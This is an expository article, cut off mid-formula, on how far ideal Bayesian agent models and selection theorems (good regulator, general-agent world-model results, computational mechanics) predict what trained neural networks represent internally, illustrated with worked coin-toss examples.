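# How far idealized Bayesian agent models predict the internals of trained AI systems

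## What a Bayesian agent model says about the inside of a network

An ideal Bayesian agent is a mathematical model of rational belief and choice. It assigns a probability to each state the world might be in, revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The idea that probabilities are degrees of belief goes back to Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century. The case for maximizing expected utility rests largely on axioms that John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Leonard Savage developed in the mid-twentieth century. Statisticians and economists use the model as a standard of good reasoning, and cognitive scientists compare people with it.

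Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, also use the model to predict what is inside a neural network. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network performs well, and no engineer writes down the resulting computation. According to several arguments, good performance pushes a network toward the ideal agent's structure. If that is right, researchers can predict something about a network's internals before examining them. How much they can predict depends on what "Bayesian" means for a network, and people use the word for claims of quite different strength.

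### The ideal agent and two coins

Someone picks one of two identical-looking coins at random, tosses it repeatedly and shows an agent the results. One coin lands heads with probability 0.7, the other with probability 0.3. The agent has to predict the next toss.

It starts from a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data: here 0.5 for each coin. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probability after the data. Griffiths (2024), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, gives the standard form:

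P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

The vertical bar means "given". P(data | hypothesis) is the likelihood, the chance of these data if the hypothesis is true. P(data) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors sum to 1.

Suppose the tosses come up heads, heads, heads, tails. The 0.7 coin produces that run with probability 0.7³ × 0.3 = 0.1029, and the 0.3 coin with probability 0.3³ × 0.7 = 0.0189. The equal priors cancel, so the posterior for the 0.7 coin is 0.1029 / (0.1029 + 0.0189), or about 0.845. The pair (0.845, 0.155) is the agent's belief state, which is the probability distribution over hidden states of the world that an ideal observer holds after a given history. The agent predicts the next toss by averaging the two coins' chances of heads, weighted by the belief state, which gives a probability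 of heads of 0.845 × 0.7 + 0.155 × 0.3, or about 0.638.

An agent can make predictions from beliefs alone, but it also needs preferences to choose an action. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, and the agent picks the action with the highest average utility under its beliefs. If utility equals money, a bet that pays 1 on heads and loses 1.5 on tails is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25 before any toss, so the agent declines it. After the four tosses the bet is worth about +0.095, so the agent accepts. Another agent with the same beliefs but a stronger dislike of losses might still decline, so a choice alone does not reveal the belief behind it.

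### What the agent has to remember

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. After a history with d more heads than tails, the odds are (7/3)ᵈ to 1, so they depend only on d. For example, three heads and a tail, in any order, give the same odds as two heads, 49 to 9.

A sufficient statistic is a summary of the history that keeps everything relevant to the prediction or decision. The full list of tosses is trivially sufficient, and the pair of counts is also sufficient. The difference d is a minimal sufficient statistic because it keeps only the relevant information.

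The minimum an agent has to keep track of depends on its prior. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) works through the example of a coin whose bias could be anything between 0 and 1. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the ideal prediction for the chance of heads is (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). This gives 0.667 after three heads and a tail but 0.75 after two heads, even though heads lead by two in both cases, so an agent facing this coin has to keep both counts.

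A network can learn the ideal predictions without being given the prior or Bayes' rule. Training reduces a score called the loss. For prediction, this is usually the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to whatever came next. Among 100,000 coins, half of each kind, an average of 6,090 open with heads, heads, heads, tails, and 3,885 of those land heads on the fifth toss. The log loss over these cases is lowest when the network's probability of heads equals that fraction, 0.638. Ortega and colleagues point out that the loss depends only on the tosses, not on which coin produced them, so the averaging over coins happens in the data.

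An agent is Bayes-optimal if it achieves the best expected score possible given a prior over situations and the observations so far. Regret is how far an agent's score falls short of the best achievable score on the same task. A network that always outputs 0.5 has a log loss of 1 bit on every toss. After the four tosses above, the Bayes-optimal prediction has an expected loss of 0.944 bits, so the network's regret on the fifth toss is 0.056 bits. Authors differ on what counts as the best achievable score. Ortega and colleagues measure regret against a predictor that already knows which coin is in play, so even the Bayes-optimal agent has some regret. With two equally likely coins, its total regret never exceeds one bit, however long the sequence.

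### Three machines with the same outputs

Regret depends only on outputs, so machines that work differently can all have zero regret. Three such machines illustrate this for histories of up to four tosses. A counter keeps the number d, adds 1 for a head, subtracts 1 for a tail, and converts the result into a prediction. A recorder keeps the whole list of tosses and recomputes the prediction from it each time. A lookup table has 31 entries, which store the right prediction for every possible history of zero to four tosses. An experiment that only feeds in such histories and reads off the predictions cannot distinguish the three.

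A table covering every history of up to 20 tosses needs more than two million entries, while the counter needs only 41 values of d. Experimenters can therefore rule out a table by making the task too big to memorize. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* did this with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

That paper (2025) reports that the networks matched the exact posterior to between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a bit, on tasks where memorization is provably impossible. This rules out a lookup table but not a system that records its whole input, which a transformer resembles in that it has access to the whole input at every step.

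The phrase "the network is Bayesian" can thus mean that the network's outputs match the ideal, which is true of all three machines. It can also mean that someone with access to the system could recover the belief state from it. Or it can mean that the system stores the belief compactly, without the rest of the history, and uses it to produce its outputs, which only the counter does.

Researchers test for recoverable beliefs with probes, which are small models trained to read a quantity, such as a belief state, from a network's activations. Activations are the numbers the network's units produce on a particular input, whereas its weights stay fixed once training ends. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) explains that probes are typically linear functions because a powerful probe could compute the quantity itself.

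In the coin task, a successful probe means very little. With heads written as +1 and tails as −1, a linear probe can recover d from the raw list of tosses by adding them up. The posterior can also be recovered from the output of any machine that predicts correctly, even a lookup table, by subtracting 0.3 from the prediction and dividing by 0.4. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2024) generalizes this to sequences whose probability does not depend on their order. If a perfect predictor's output passes through some intermediate quantity, that quantity is a sufficient statistic and fixes the posterior. Because good prediction already makes the posterior recoverable, finding it with a probe adds no evidence of a special mechanism.

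Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, use the term "readout fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a network performs Bayesian computation because a posterior can be decoded from it. Their example is an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a network to estimate a stimulus from two noisy cues, froze it, and attached its hidden layer to a new network that also received a third cue. The combined network used all three cues optimally, which suggested that the hidden layer held a posterior. But a "copycat" layer that just passes on the first two cues would work equally well. Kalburge and Lengyel therefore also check whether the raw input can still be decoded, since a layer that holds only the posterior has discarded it. They also allow for a weaker case, in which the belief is linearly readable but the layer keeps other information that the system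 may need later. A network that retains all its input may therefore still use a belief.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) uses a definition from computer science to compare internal structure. One machine simulates another if every state of the second maps to a state of the first, with matching transitions and outputs. The counter simulates the recorder because every list maps to its difference. The recorder does not simulate the counter, because the counter can return to an earlier state and the recorder never does. Two machines can therefore produce identical outputs but differ in structure, and the training loss does not favour the smaller one. Ortega and colleagues note that their objective does not enforce minimality and that training from different random starting weights can produce different machines. When they trained a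 small recurrent network on coin tosses, its memory states closely resembled the ideal grid of head and tail counts, so training can produce a compact memory even though the loss does not require one.

Intervening on a belief tests whether it drives behaviour. Changing the counter's stored number from 2 to −2 lowers its prediction from 0.638 to 0.362. If the recorder had a display that showed d but fed into nothing, a probe could read the display perfectly, but overwriting it would change no prediction. Li and colleagues include this distinction in their criteria for a world model, which they define as a simple representation, inside a network, of the state of whatever produced its input. They call such a model "causal" only if it predicts some varying aspect of the output, and "learned" only if an equally simple probe cannot already find it in the input.

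### What is computed, and how

Cognitive scientists had the same problem when studying people. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed studying information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures that reach or approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out. The counter, the recorder and the lookup table are different algorithms with the same computational-level description.

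Bayesian models of human thought usually belong to the computational level. Critics objected that people can hardly be calculating Bayes' rule whenever they draw a conclusion from limited evidence. According to Griffiths, defenders reply that the model sets a target for psychologists, whose proposed mechanisms must produce behaviour consistent with it. Some neuroscientists went further and inferred from near-optimal perception that neurons represent probability distributions and combine them by Bayes' rule. In *How does Bayesian reverse-engineering work?*, Zednik and Jäkel (2014) compare this reasoning to the "no miracles" argument in philosophy of science, which holds that a theory's success would be a miracle unless the theory were true. They find the support for it weak, partly because Maloney and Mamassian showed that any observer that weights its cues correctly in a linear sum can match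 the Bayesian observer's performance, as can a suitably constructed lookup table. Zednik and Jäkel still consider the Bayesian model a good source of hypotheses about mechanisms, which researchers then have to test separately.

This approach has an advantage with language models that it lacks with brains, because developers choose a model's training objective and so know it exactly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) shows what one can predict from the objective alone. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common string, even on tasks where frequency is irrelevant. GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29. The prediction required no knowledge of GPT-4's internals, and its success does not show which algorithm produced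 the errors.

Coherence arguments about utility functions have the same limit. According to these arguments, an agent that avoids sure losses must act as if it maximizes expected utility. *Selection Theorems*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, describes the link between such a theorem and the agent's low-level implementation as "behavioral equivalence". An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem without containing a utility function.

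### Two senses of "Bayesian"

It is also ambiguous which process is supposed to be Bayesian. One candidate is the trained network, with its weights fixed, as it reads its input. The hypotheses are the two coins, and the data are the tosses so far. For language models, this is an account of in-context learning, in which a trained model adapts to examples in its input. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed that the model implicitly infers a hidden concept behind the prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the process as amortized inference, in which the network learns the computationally demanding rule once, during training, and then approximates the rule's answers without running Bayes' rule over a written-down prior.

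The other candidate is training itself. The hypotheses are then functions from inputs to outputs, such as "output 0.5 whatever happens" or "convert d into a prediction", and the data are the training set. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) defines the prior of a function as the probability that a network with random weights computes it. The posterior is the same probability among only those random networks that fit the training set. The paper compares this posterior with how often ordinary training finds each function.

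Neither sense implies the other. An engineer could set the counter's weights by hand, and without any training it would update on tosses as the ideal agent does. Training could also sample functions exactly according to their posterior and produce a network that labels single images, with no sequence of evidence to update on.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses both senses in one model. In one experiment, transformers learn to predict draws from urns that hold different mixtures of balls. One possible strategy is a Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the urns in the training set. It is like the two-coin agent but with more coins. The two-coin agent's belief keeps wandering when it sees a fair coin, because 0.5 is not among its hypotheses. Another strategy is a Bayesian predictor whose prior covers every urn the experimenters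 could have drawn. The paper models training as a shift of posterior probability between these strategies, based on how well each fits the data and how complex it is. The resulting formula predicts the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, without access to the weights. It would fit equally well whether a network kept running counts of the balls or reread the whole sequence.

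## From competent behaviour to world models and memory

A selection theorem shows what structure an agent must have if it performs well or survives selection, whether by evolution, competition for profit or the training of a neural network. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a research programme on these theorems in his 2021 essay *Selection Theorems*. He wanted to know what the main components of the surviving agents are, what passes between those components, and how they relate to the underlying cells or weights. He expected the answers to help most with understanding human values and, after that, with predicting traits that developers select for by accident. The programme includes coherence theorems, which concern an agent's choices among bets, as well as theorems about what a competent agent has to know about its environment and what it has to remember.

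### Regulators that ignore the system

An influential early result of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. They hoped this would give brain science a theoretical basis, since a brain regulates the conditions an animal needs to survive.

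In Conant and Ashby's setup, a system is in some state, a regulator responds, and the two together determine an outcome. Regulation succeeds if the outcome varies as little as possible. They measure this variation by the outcome's entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcome becomes harder to predict.

To prove this, suppose that in a certain state the regulator sometimes picks a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common makes the outcomes more uneven, which lowers the entropy. If a regulator minimizes the entropy, then all the responses it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. Picking among them at random serves no purpose, so the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state. Its responses are then a function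 of the system's states, which is all that Conant and Ashby mean by "model".

However, a function can be constant. A cold store's cooling unit might, at full power, hold the temperature at −20 °C in any weather. A controller that always selects full power then produces an outcome with zero entropy. This controller is optimal and very simple, and it counts as a model of the weather although it never responds to it. A controller that reliably spoiled the food would also count, because entropy measures only how much an outcome varies, not whether it is desirable. For the same reason, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do not treat a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model.

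One response is to turn the theorem into a claim about interpretation. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They show that an observer can still interpret any agent that performs a regulation task as having one. This result applies very widely, but it leaves open what is inside the agent.

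### Memory and a choice of problems

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) tries to recover a claim about the regulator's internal structure. He first changes the setup so that the regulator sees only data about the system's state, and maximizes expected utility instead of minimizing entropy. If two sets of data lead to the same posterior, they pose the same decision problem, and the simplest optimal regulator gives the same response to both. Its output therefore depends only on the posterior. This is still a result about behaviour, and a later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, stresses that neither the original theorem nor this variant implies anything about internal structure.

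Wentworth then adds a memory. Data arrive in two rounds. The regulator stores something between them, and the second round determines which problem it has to solve.

Suppose an agent watches some tosses of one of the two coins from the previous section, then has to decide from memory whether to bet on one more toss. If the bet is always at even money, the agent only needs to remember whether heads or tails came up more often, which takes one bit. Now suppose the bet pays 1 on heads and the seller names a price only after the tossing has stopped. If the agent saw one more head than tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.58. If it saw two more, the probability is 0.638. At a price of 0.60 the agent should refuse in the first case and buy in the second, so its memory has to distinguish them. For any two different beliefs about the next toss, there is a price at which the agent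 should buy under one and refuse under the other, so the memory has to preserve the whole belief state. If the agent is also penalized for storage, the memory should keep nothing else.

Wentworth proves the general version for a regulator that decides optimally, receives information in more than one round, stores as little as it can, and could face sufficiently varied problems in the second round. "Sufficiently varied" means that for any two different posteriors, at least one possible problem has a different best answer under each. The regulator's memory then has exactly one state for each posterior, but the result doesn't determine how the memory encodes it.

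Researchers could apply the theorem to a neural network by treating the memory as either the internal state that a recurrent network carries from one input to the next, or the weights, which carry information from the training data to later inputs. Neither fits the theorem's conditions exactly, because trained networks are rarely optimal and an ordinary loss does not penalize stored information. The theorem also does not cover agents that are good but not optimal. More recent results start from a bound on regret, which researchers can at least estimate.

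### Causal models from decisions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider agents that keep performing well when the environment changes. A causal model is a graph of which variables influence which, together with the probabilities attached to each influence. Unlike a table of correlations, it also predicts what happens after an intervention, such as fixing or flipping a variable's value. For example, a classifier may have to infer a disease from a symptom that the disease causes. Its training data are compatible with causation in either direction, but the right diagnosis after an intervention on the symptom depends on which direction is correct.

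Richens and Everitt ask for the agent's decision under mixtures of interventions, where one intervention occurs with probability q and another occurs otherwise. As q rises, the best decision changes at some value of q where the old and new decisions have equal expected utility. This equality gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. They prove that, for almost all tasks of the kind they study, optimal decisions under all such mixtures determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences utility. If the agent has some regret, the recovered model is approximate, and for small regret its error grows in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that anyone with an approximate causal model can work out low-regret decisions.

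The exceptions that "almost all" allows for are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of a payoff but never its average, so that no decision depends on it. The more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the environment. The result therefore covers classification and forecasting but not a robot that moves around. The agent also has to know which intervention has occurred.

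### Either-or goals

Richens and colleagues drop the restriction on the agent's influence and vary the goal instead of the environment. Their environment has finitely many states. At each step the agent sees the current state and takes an action, and together these determine the probability of each possible next state. These transition probabilities stay fixed over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of all the transition probabilities with bounded error, so it has to predict what actions do, not just represent the current state.

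A goal-conditioned agent receives a goal and the history so far, and outputs an action. The simplest goals name a state or action that has to occur now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine these into sequences or allow alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. The theorem assumes that the agent does not randomize, but nothing else about how it works or was trained.

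The proof extracts one transition probability at a time. Let P be the unknown probability that a certain action in state s leads to state s′. An observer gives the agent a goal with two branches:

- press button A first, then attempt the transition N times and succeed at most k times; or
- press button B first, then attempt the transition N times and succeed more than k times.

Once the agent is in state s, it cannot influence whether an attempt succeeds, so the number of successes behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin with bias P. All the agent can do is choose the likelier branch, and its first action shows which one it chose.

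In an example with P = 0.3 and N = 10, the best agent presses B when k is 2, because "more than two successes" has probability 0.617. It presses A when k is 3, because "at most three" has probability 0.650. An observer who raises k step by step sees the switch at 3 and estimates P as 3/10. A weaker agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse branch whenever that branch is at least half as likely as the better one. Its switch can come anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, so the estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

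Each attempt adds two subgoals and the button adds one, so N attempts need a depth of 2N + 1. Richens and colleagues bound the distance between the switching point and the average number of successes, and obtain

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.2, the error is at most about 0.11. For P = 0.01, the bound is about 0.022, which is larger than the probability. A transition this rare will most likely not happen in 25 attempts. An agent that considered it impossible would therefore make the same choices on these goals as an agent that knew the true probability.

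Deeper goals tighten the bound even for poor agents. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate must still encode P to within 0.11 if P is 0.5 and the guarantee extends to depth 401. Rare transitions require much deeper goals. By this bound, reducing the error to 0.001 for P = 0.01 takes a depth of about 25,000, although Richens and colleagues derive a sharper estimate for small failure rates and long goals.

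Competence at every goal up to depth n is a severe requirement, but the proof uses only the either-or goals. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transitions to estimate. With 25 attempts at each, k takes 26 values, so there are 52,000 goals.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment of that size. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents, and then reconstructed the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The reconstruction still worked, and its average error fell as the agents mastered deeper goals, roughly in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as in the theorem. In this environment at least, good average performance was enough for the method to work.

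### Agents with immediate goals

The bound is undefined at depth 1, where every goal has to come true immediately after the first action. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for such goals while its choices place no limit on any single transition probability.

This is because an immediate goal only requires the agent to rank its actions. To reach s′ in one step, the agent must know which action is most likely to get it there, but it would make the same choice whether the chances were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. In an either-or goal with many attempts, the agent instead compares a probability with a number that the observer can change.

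An agent with a single long-term goal lies in between. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) assumes a uniform prior over transition probabilities and an agent that maximizes one reward over time. In an environment with n states and m actions, learning the agent's optimal policy then provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. This is because, by symmetry, each of the mⁿ ways to assign an action to every state is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments.

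For 20 states and 5 actions this comes to about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment has 1,900 independent probabilities. Listing the action the agent takes in each state requires the same 46 bits, so that list carries all the information in question. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form of the agent's model, and their result is compatible with an agent that has no component recognizable as a model.

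### What it means to contain a model

The same caution applies to general agents. A huge lookup table from histories and goals to actions could satisfy the assumptions of Richens and colleagues, and an observer could reconstruct the environment from its entries. Richens and colleagues say that they prove the policy encodes a world model, but do not prove that the agent uses it, for instance to plan.

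They also argue that a network's activations must encode the world model, since the policy is a function of the activations. But the observer assembles that model from the agent's responses to thousands of goals, and on any one goal the activations need to contain only enough information to choose the next action. The network as a whole must hold all the information, but a probe trained on activations could miss most of it.

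The model recovered from the agent's choices matches the true environment to within the error bound. In coherence theorems, by contrast, an agent's beliefs are whatever makes its choices consistent, whether or not they are accurate. The recovered model is still less than a full causal model. Suppose the state has two parts, such as temperature and pressure, and one affects the other within a single time step. The transition probabilities usually fit either direction of influence, so an agent can pursue every goal optimally without knowing which is right. It would need to know the direction to cope with interventions on temperature or pressure. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

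### Randomized choices and hidden states

Many trained agents choose their actions partly at random, and few see the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, with some trade-offs.

An agent that flips a fair coin to choose between the two buttons, then carries out the chosen branch perfectly, succeeds half the time. This satisfies a failure rate of 0.5, but an observer learns nothing about P from the agent's choices. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. An agent that meets this requirement must press the button for the better branch more than half the time whenever the gap between the branches is wide, so the observer looks for the point at which the agent switches from pressing one button most often to pressing the other. The resulting bound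 is looser, at about 0.21 instead of 0.11 for P = 0.5, depth 51 and a failure rate of 0.2.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals suffice. The goals used by Richens and colleagues combine many alternative sequences. For example, three successes in ten attempts can occur in 120 different orders. Cifuentes needs only two sequences at a time, one in which the transition succeeds r times in a row and one in which it fails t times in a row. Suppose the transition succeeds with probability P = 0.3. An optimal agent then prefers one success to four failures in a row, but prefers three failures in a row to one success. These two choices imply that P is at least (1 − P)⁴ and at most (1 − P)³, so it lies between 0.276 and 0.318.

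The extension to hidden states is less informative than it sounds. It implies that a competent agent knows the transition probabilities between states even when every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains that it arises because the goals refer to the hidden states themselves, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. Since nothing penalizes delay, moving at random is an optimal way to carry out either branch of a goal, and the agent needs to know the transition probabilities only for its first choice. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the hidden environment. A penalty for delay might also make the theorem false.

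### What a memory has to keep apart

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, instead considers questions about observations. After some history, the agent bets yes or no on whether a particular observation will occur if certain actions follow. Nayebi assumes only that the agent's average regret is low over some distribution of histories and questions, without requiring competence on every question, and allows the agent to randomize.

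Suppose that the event has a probability of 0.75. The best agent always bets yes and wins 75% of the time. An agent that bets no with probability w wins with probability 0.75 − 0.5w. Nayebi expresses regret as a fraction of the best achievable success rate, which gives 0.5w / 0.75, or 0.667w. The general formula is

regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

where w is the probability of the wrong bet and the margin m is the distance between the event's probability and 0.5. The factor after w approaches 1 for events that are nearly certain one way or the other. For events close to a coin flip it approaches zero, because a wrong bet then costs almost nothing. Low regret therefore rules out frequent mistakes only where the evidence clearly favours one side.

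The memory theorem follows from this formula. Suppose a robot is in one of two identical-looking corridors, which it can tell apart only by remembering the door it came through. Turning left leads to a charger with probability 0.75 in the first corridor and 0.25 in the second. If the robot's memory merges the two histories, it bets on finding the charger with the same probability q in both corridors. It then makes the worse bet with probability 1 − q in the first and q in the second, which averages to one half for any q. Its average regret on this bet is therefore at least 0.333, half the factor of 0.667.

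Nayebi's general result considers random draws of a question and a pair of histories with the same last observation. In some draws, the two histories call for opposite bets, each with at least a given margin. The share of all draws in which the histories conflict in this way and the agent's memory merges them can be at most twice the average regret divided by the factor. With a margin of 0.25, the factor is 0.667, so an average regret of 0.05 gives a limit of 2 × 0.05 / 0.667, or 0.15. How much this constrains an agent depends on how often the test draws conflicting pairs. If they make up less than 15% of the draws, the bound allows the memory to merge all of them.

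Nayebi describes the result as showing that agents need belief-like memory. "Belief-like" is an important qualifier because the theorem only requires memory to preserve distinctions that change a confident bet. If two coins had the same bias, an agent would not need to remember evidence about which one was in play, although an ideal observer's belief state would include that evidence.

The timing of the question also matters. In Nayebi's model, the memory depends only on the history, and the question arrives afterwards, as in Wentworth's second round. The memory must therefore be usable for any question in the distribution. A network that receives the question first can discard irrelevant information as it processes the history. A transformer can reread the whole history after the question arrives. Its stored input keeps different histories distinct, so it satisfies the theorem without a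 compact summary.

### Fair bets and threshold bets

A yes-or-no bet shows which side of 0.5 a probability lies on, but not its value. In the coin example, an agent that only bets at even money on the next toss behaves the same way whether its probability of heads is 0.58 or 0.638. Bets on longer runs of tosses could separate those two beliefs, because an event may have a probability above 0.5 under one belief and below 0.5 under the other. But some differences can't be detected this way. Nayebi constructs two environments, each with four hidden states, whose underlying probabilities differ after a certain history even though every possible question has the same best answer in both. An observer with unlimited access to an optimal agent's fair bets could not tell which environment the agent was in.

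Threshold bets solve this problem. The observer offers the agent a choice between winning if an event occurs and winning with a known probability in a lottery, then repeats the offer with different lotteries. Suppose there are 20 lotteries, with probabilities 0.025, 0.075 and so on up to 0.975. An optimal agent that gives heads a probability of 0.638 prefers betting on heads to 13 of the lotteries, so the observer estimates its probability as 13/20, or 0.65. If the agent's probability is 0.58, it prefers betting on heads to 12 of them, and the estimate is 0.60. The price in the memory example and k in the either-or goals played the same role as the lottery's probability.

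For imperfect agents the guarantee is weaker than the example suggests. With K lotteries, Nayebi bounds the average squared error of the estimate by twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). At a regret of 0.05 and 20 lotteries, the typical error (the square root of that average) could be as high as 0.32, which is nearly useless for a probability. Lowering this bound to 0.05 with the same number of lotteries requires an average regret of about 0.001. The cause is again that mistakes near the threshold add little regret, so an agent can misjudge a probability by a fair amount and still do well if few of the lotteries fall between its estimate and the truth.

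Nayebi repeats the reconstruction of Richens and colleagues with average regret in place of their worst-case requirement, and the result is similar. The error bound contains a term proportional to the average regret, and more attempts do not shrink it. An agent with good average performance could therefore be badly wrong about a few transitions, however deep its goals are. The experiments in the 20-state environment are encouraging on this point, but they too measured average errors.

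### Same knowledge, different formats

Each of these theorems depends on its set of tasks. Some regulators need only a constant response, immediate goals require only rankings, and an even-money bet on the coins requires only a single bit. Agents need exact probabilities only when the tasks compare those probabilities with many different numbers. Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions "never tested by the goals". A researcher who wants to predict a network's contents from its competence therefore has to know what its training tested, and a high score on a broad benchmark does not show that.

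Nayebi also derives results about how memory is organized. If the questions fall into separate groups, a low-regret agent's memory has to preserve the distinctions that each group requires, which Nayebi calls informational modularity. If the environment switches between regimes that reverse which bets are best, the memory has to track the current regime. Nayebi compares this to the way moods influence behaviour across many tasks. Both results require the memory to hold certain information but don't specify how it is arranged. A single vector that mixed all the information together would satisfy them, without separate modules or a component devoted to the regime, as long as it preserved every distinction.

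In the strongest structural result, Nayebi proves that two capable agents end up with matching representations if their regret on the same tests approaches zero and neither memory makes distinctions beyond those that the confident bets require. The second assumption is another form of the minimality condition from Wentworth's repair, and the conclusion fails without it. For example, the counter and the recorder from the previous section predict equally well, but their representations don't match, because relabelling the counter's states cannot restore the information it has discarded.

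Even minimal memories match only up to relabelling. After at most four tosses, the number of heads minus the number of tails takes one of nine values from −4 to 4. One agent could store this difference as a number, and another could assign each value its own arbitrary four-bit code. Each memory can be translated into the other, so they match in Nayebi's sense. A linear probe could read the difference from the first agent's memory but would fail on the second with most choices of code.

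## From next-token prediction to belief states

Developers train language models mainly to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. From the late 1980s onwards, physicists developed a theory called computational mechanics to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. It implies that an ideal next-token predictor has to keep track of much more about the process behind the text than which token comes next. Some researchers now use the theory to predict the geometry of a transformer's activations before they look at them.

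### Histories with the same future

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, group together histories that give the same probability to every possible future, of every length, and call each group a causal state. A causal state captures only the part of the past that makes a statistical difference to what follows, and "causal" here does not refer to interventions.

Shalizi and Crutchfield mostly consider infinitely long pasts. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) apply the same definition to histories of any length, which suits a network that starts each text with no context. For the two coins from earlier, this puts three heads and a tail in the same group as two heads.

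Causal states predict as well as the full history, and no equally good memory is smaller. Suppose rain has probability 0.9 after some histories and 0.1 after others, and both kinds are equally common. A memory that merges them can only forecast 0.5, which leaves one bit of uncertainty instead of 0.47. An ideal predictor therefore can't merge two causal states, though it may split one, as the recorder of coin tosses does. Its memory always determines the causal state, so it holds at least as much information as the causal state. If it holds no more, the two differ only in their labels, except on histories with probability zero.

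The proofs assume that the statistics of the process stay constant, and that the predictor knows them exactly and has to predict futures of every length. Two histories might imply the same probabilities for the next five symbols but different ones for the sixth. A memory that merged them would be smaller and would predict the next five symbols just as well.

The current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state, so a predictor never has to revisit earlier symbols. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) calls this property unifilarity. The causal states and the transitions between them make up the process's ε-machine, the smallest ideal predictor of that process.

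### Why prediction can take more memory than generation

A machine that produces a sequence can often use less memory than an observer who predicts it. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) studies a coin whose tosses depend slightly on the previous toss. If each toss repeats the last result with probability 0.51, an observer has to remember that result, which takes a full bit. If the probability were exactly 0.5, the observer would need no memory.

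A generator can produce the same sequence by making 98% of the tosses fair and copying the last result in the other 2%. If it selects between the two one step ahead, it has to store a result only when the next toss will be a copy. It therefore stores nothing 98% of the time, and the entropy of its state is only 0.16 bits. The observer cannot tell which tosses will be copies, so it has to store every result. Ruebeck and colleagues attribute a three-state generator of this kind to Wolfgang Löhr and construct an even smaller one.

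A predictor therefore has to learn how the process works, which a neural network does during training, and then work out from each new sequence what state the process is in.

### Updating a belief about hidden states

Much of the work on networks uses hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random among unseen states and emits a visible token at each step. In the zero-one-random process, the tokens follow a cycle of a 0, a 1 and a random bit. It has three hidden states:

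- S0 emits 0 and moves to S1;
- S1 emits 1 and moves to SR;
- SR emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves to S0.

An observer who knows these rules but not the starting point begins with a probability of 1/3 for each state. Let η be the row of probabilities that makes up the observer's belief state. For each token x there is a matrix T(x), whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process emits x and moves to state j, given that it was in state i. After the observer sees x, the new belief is

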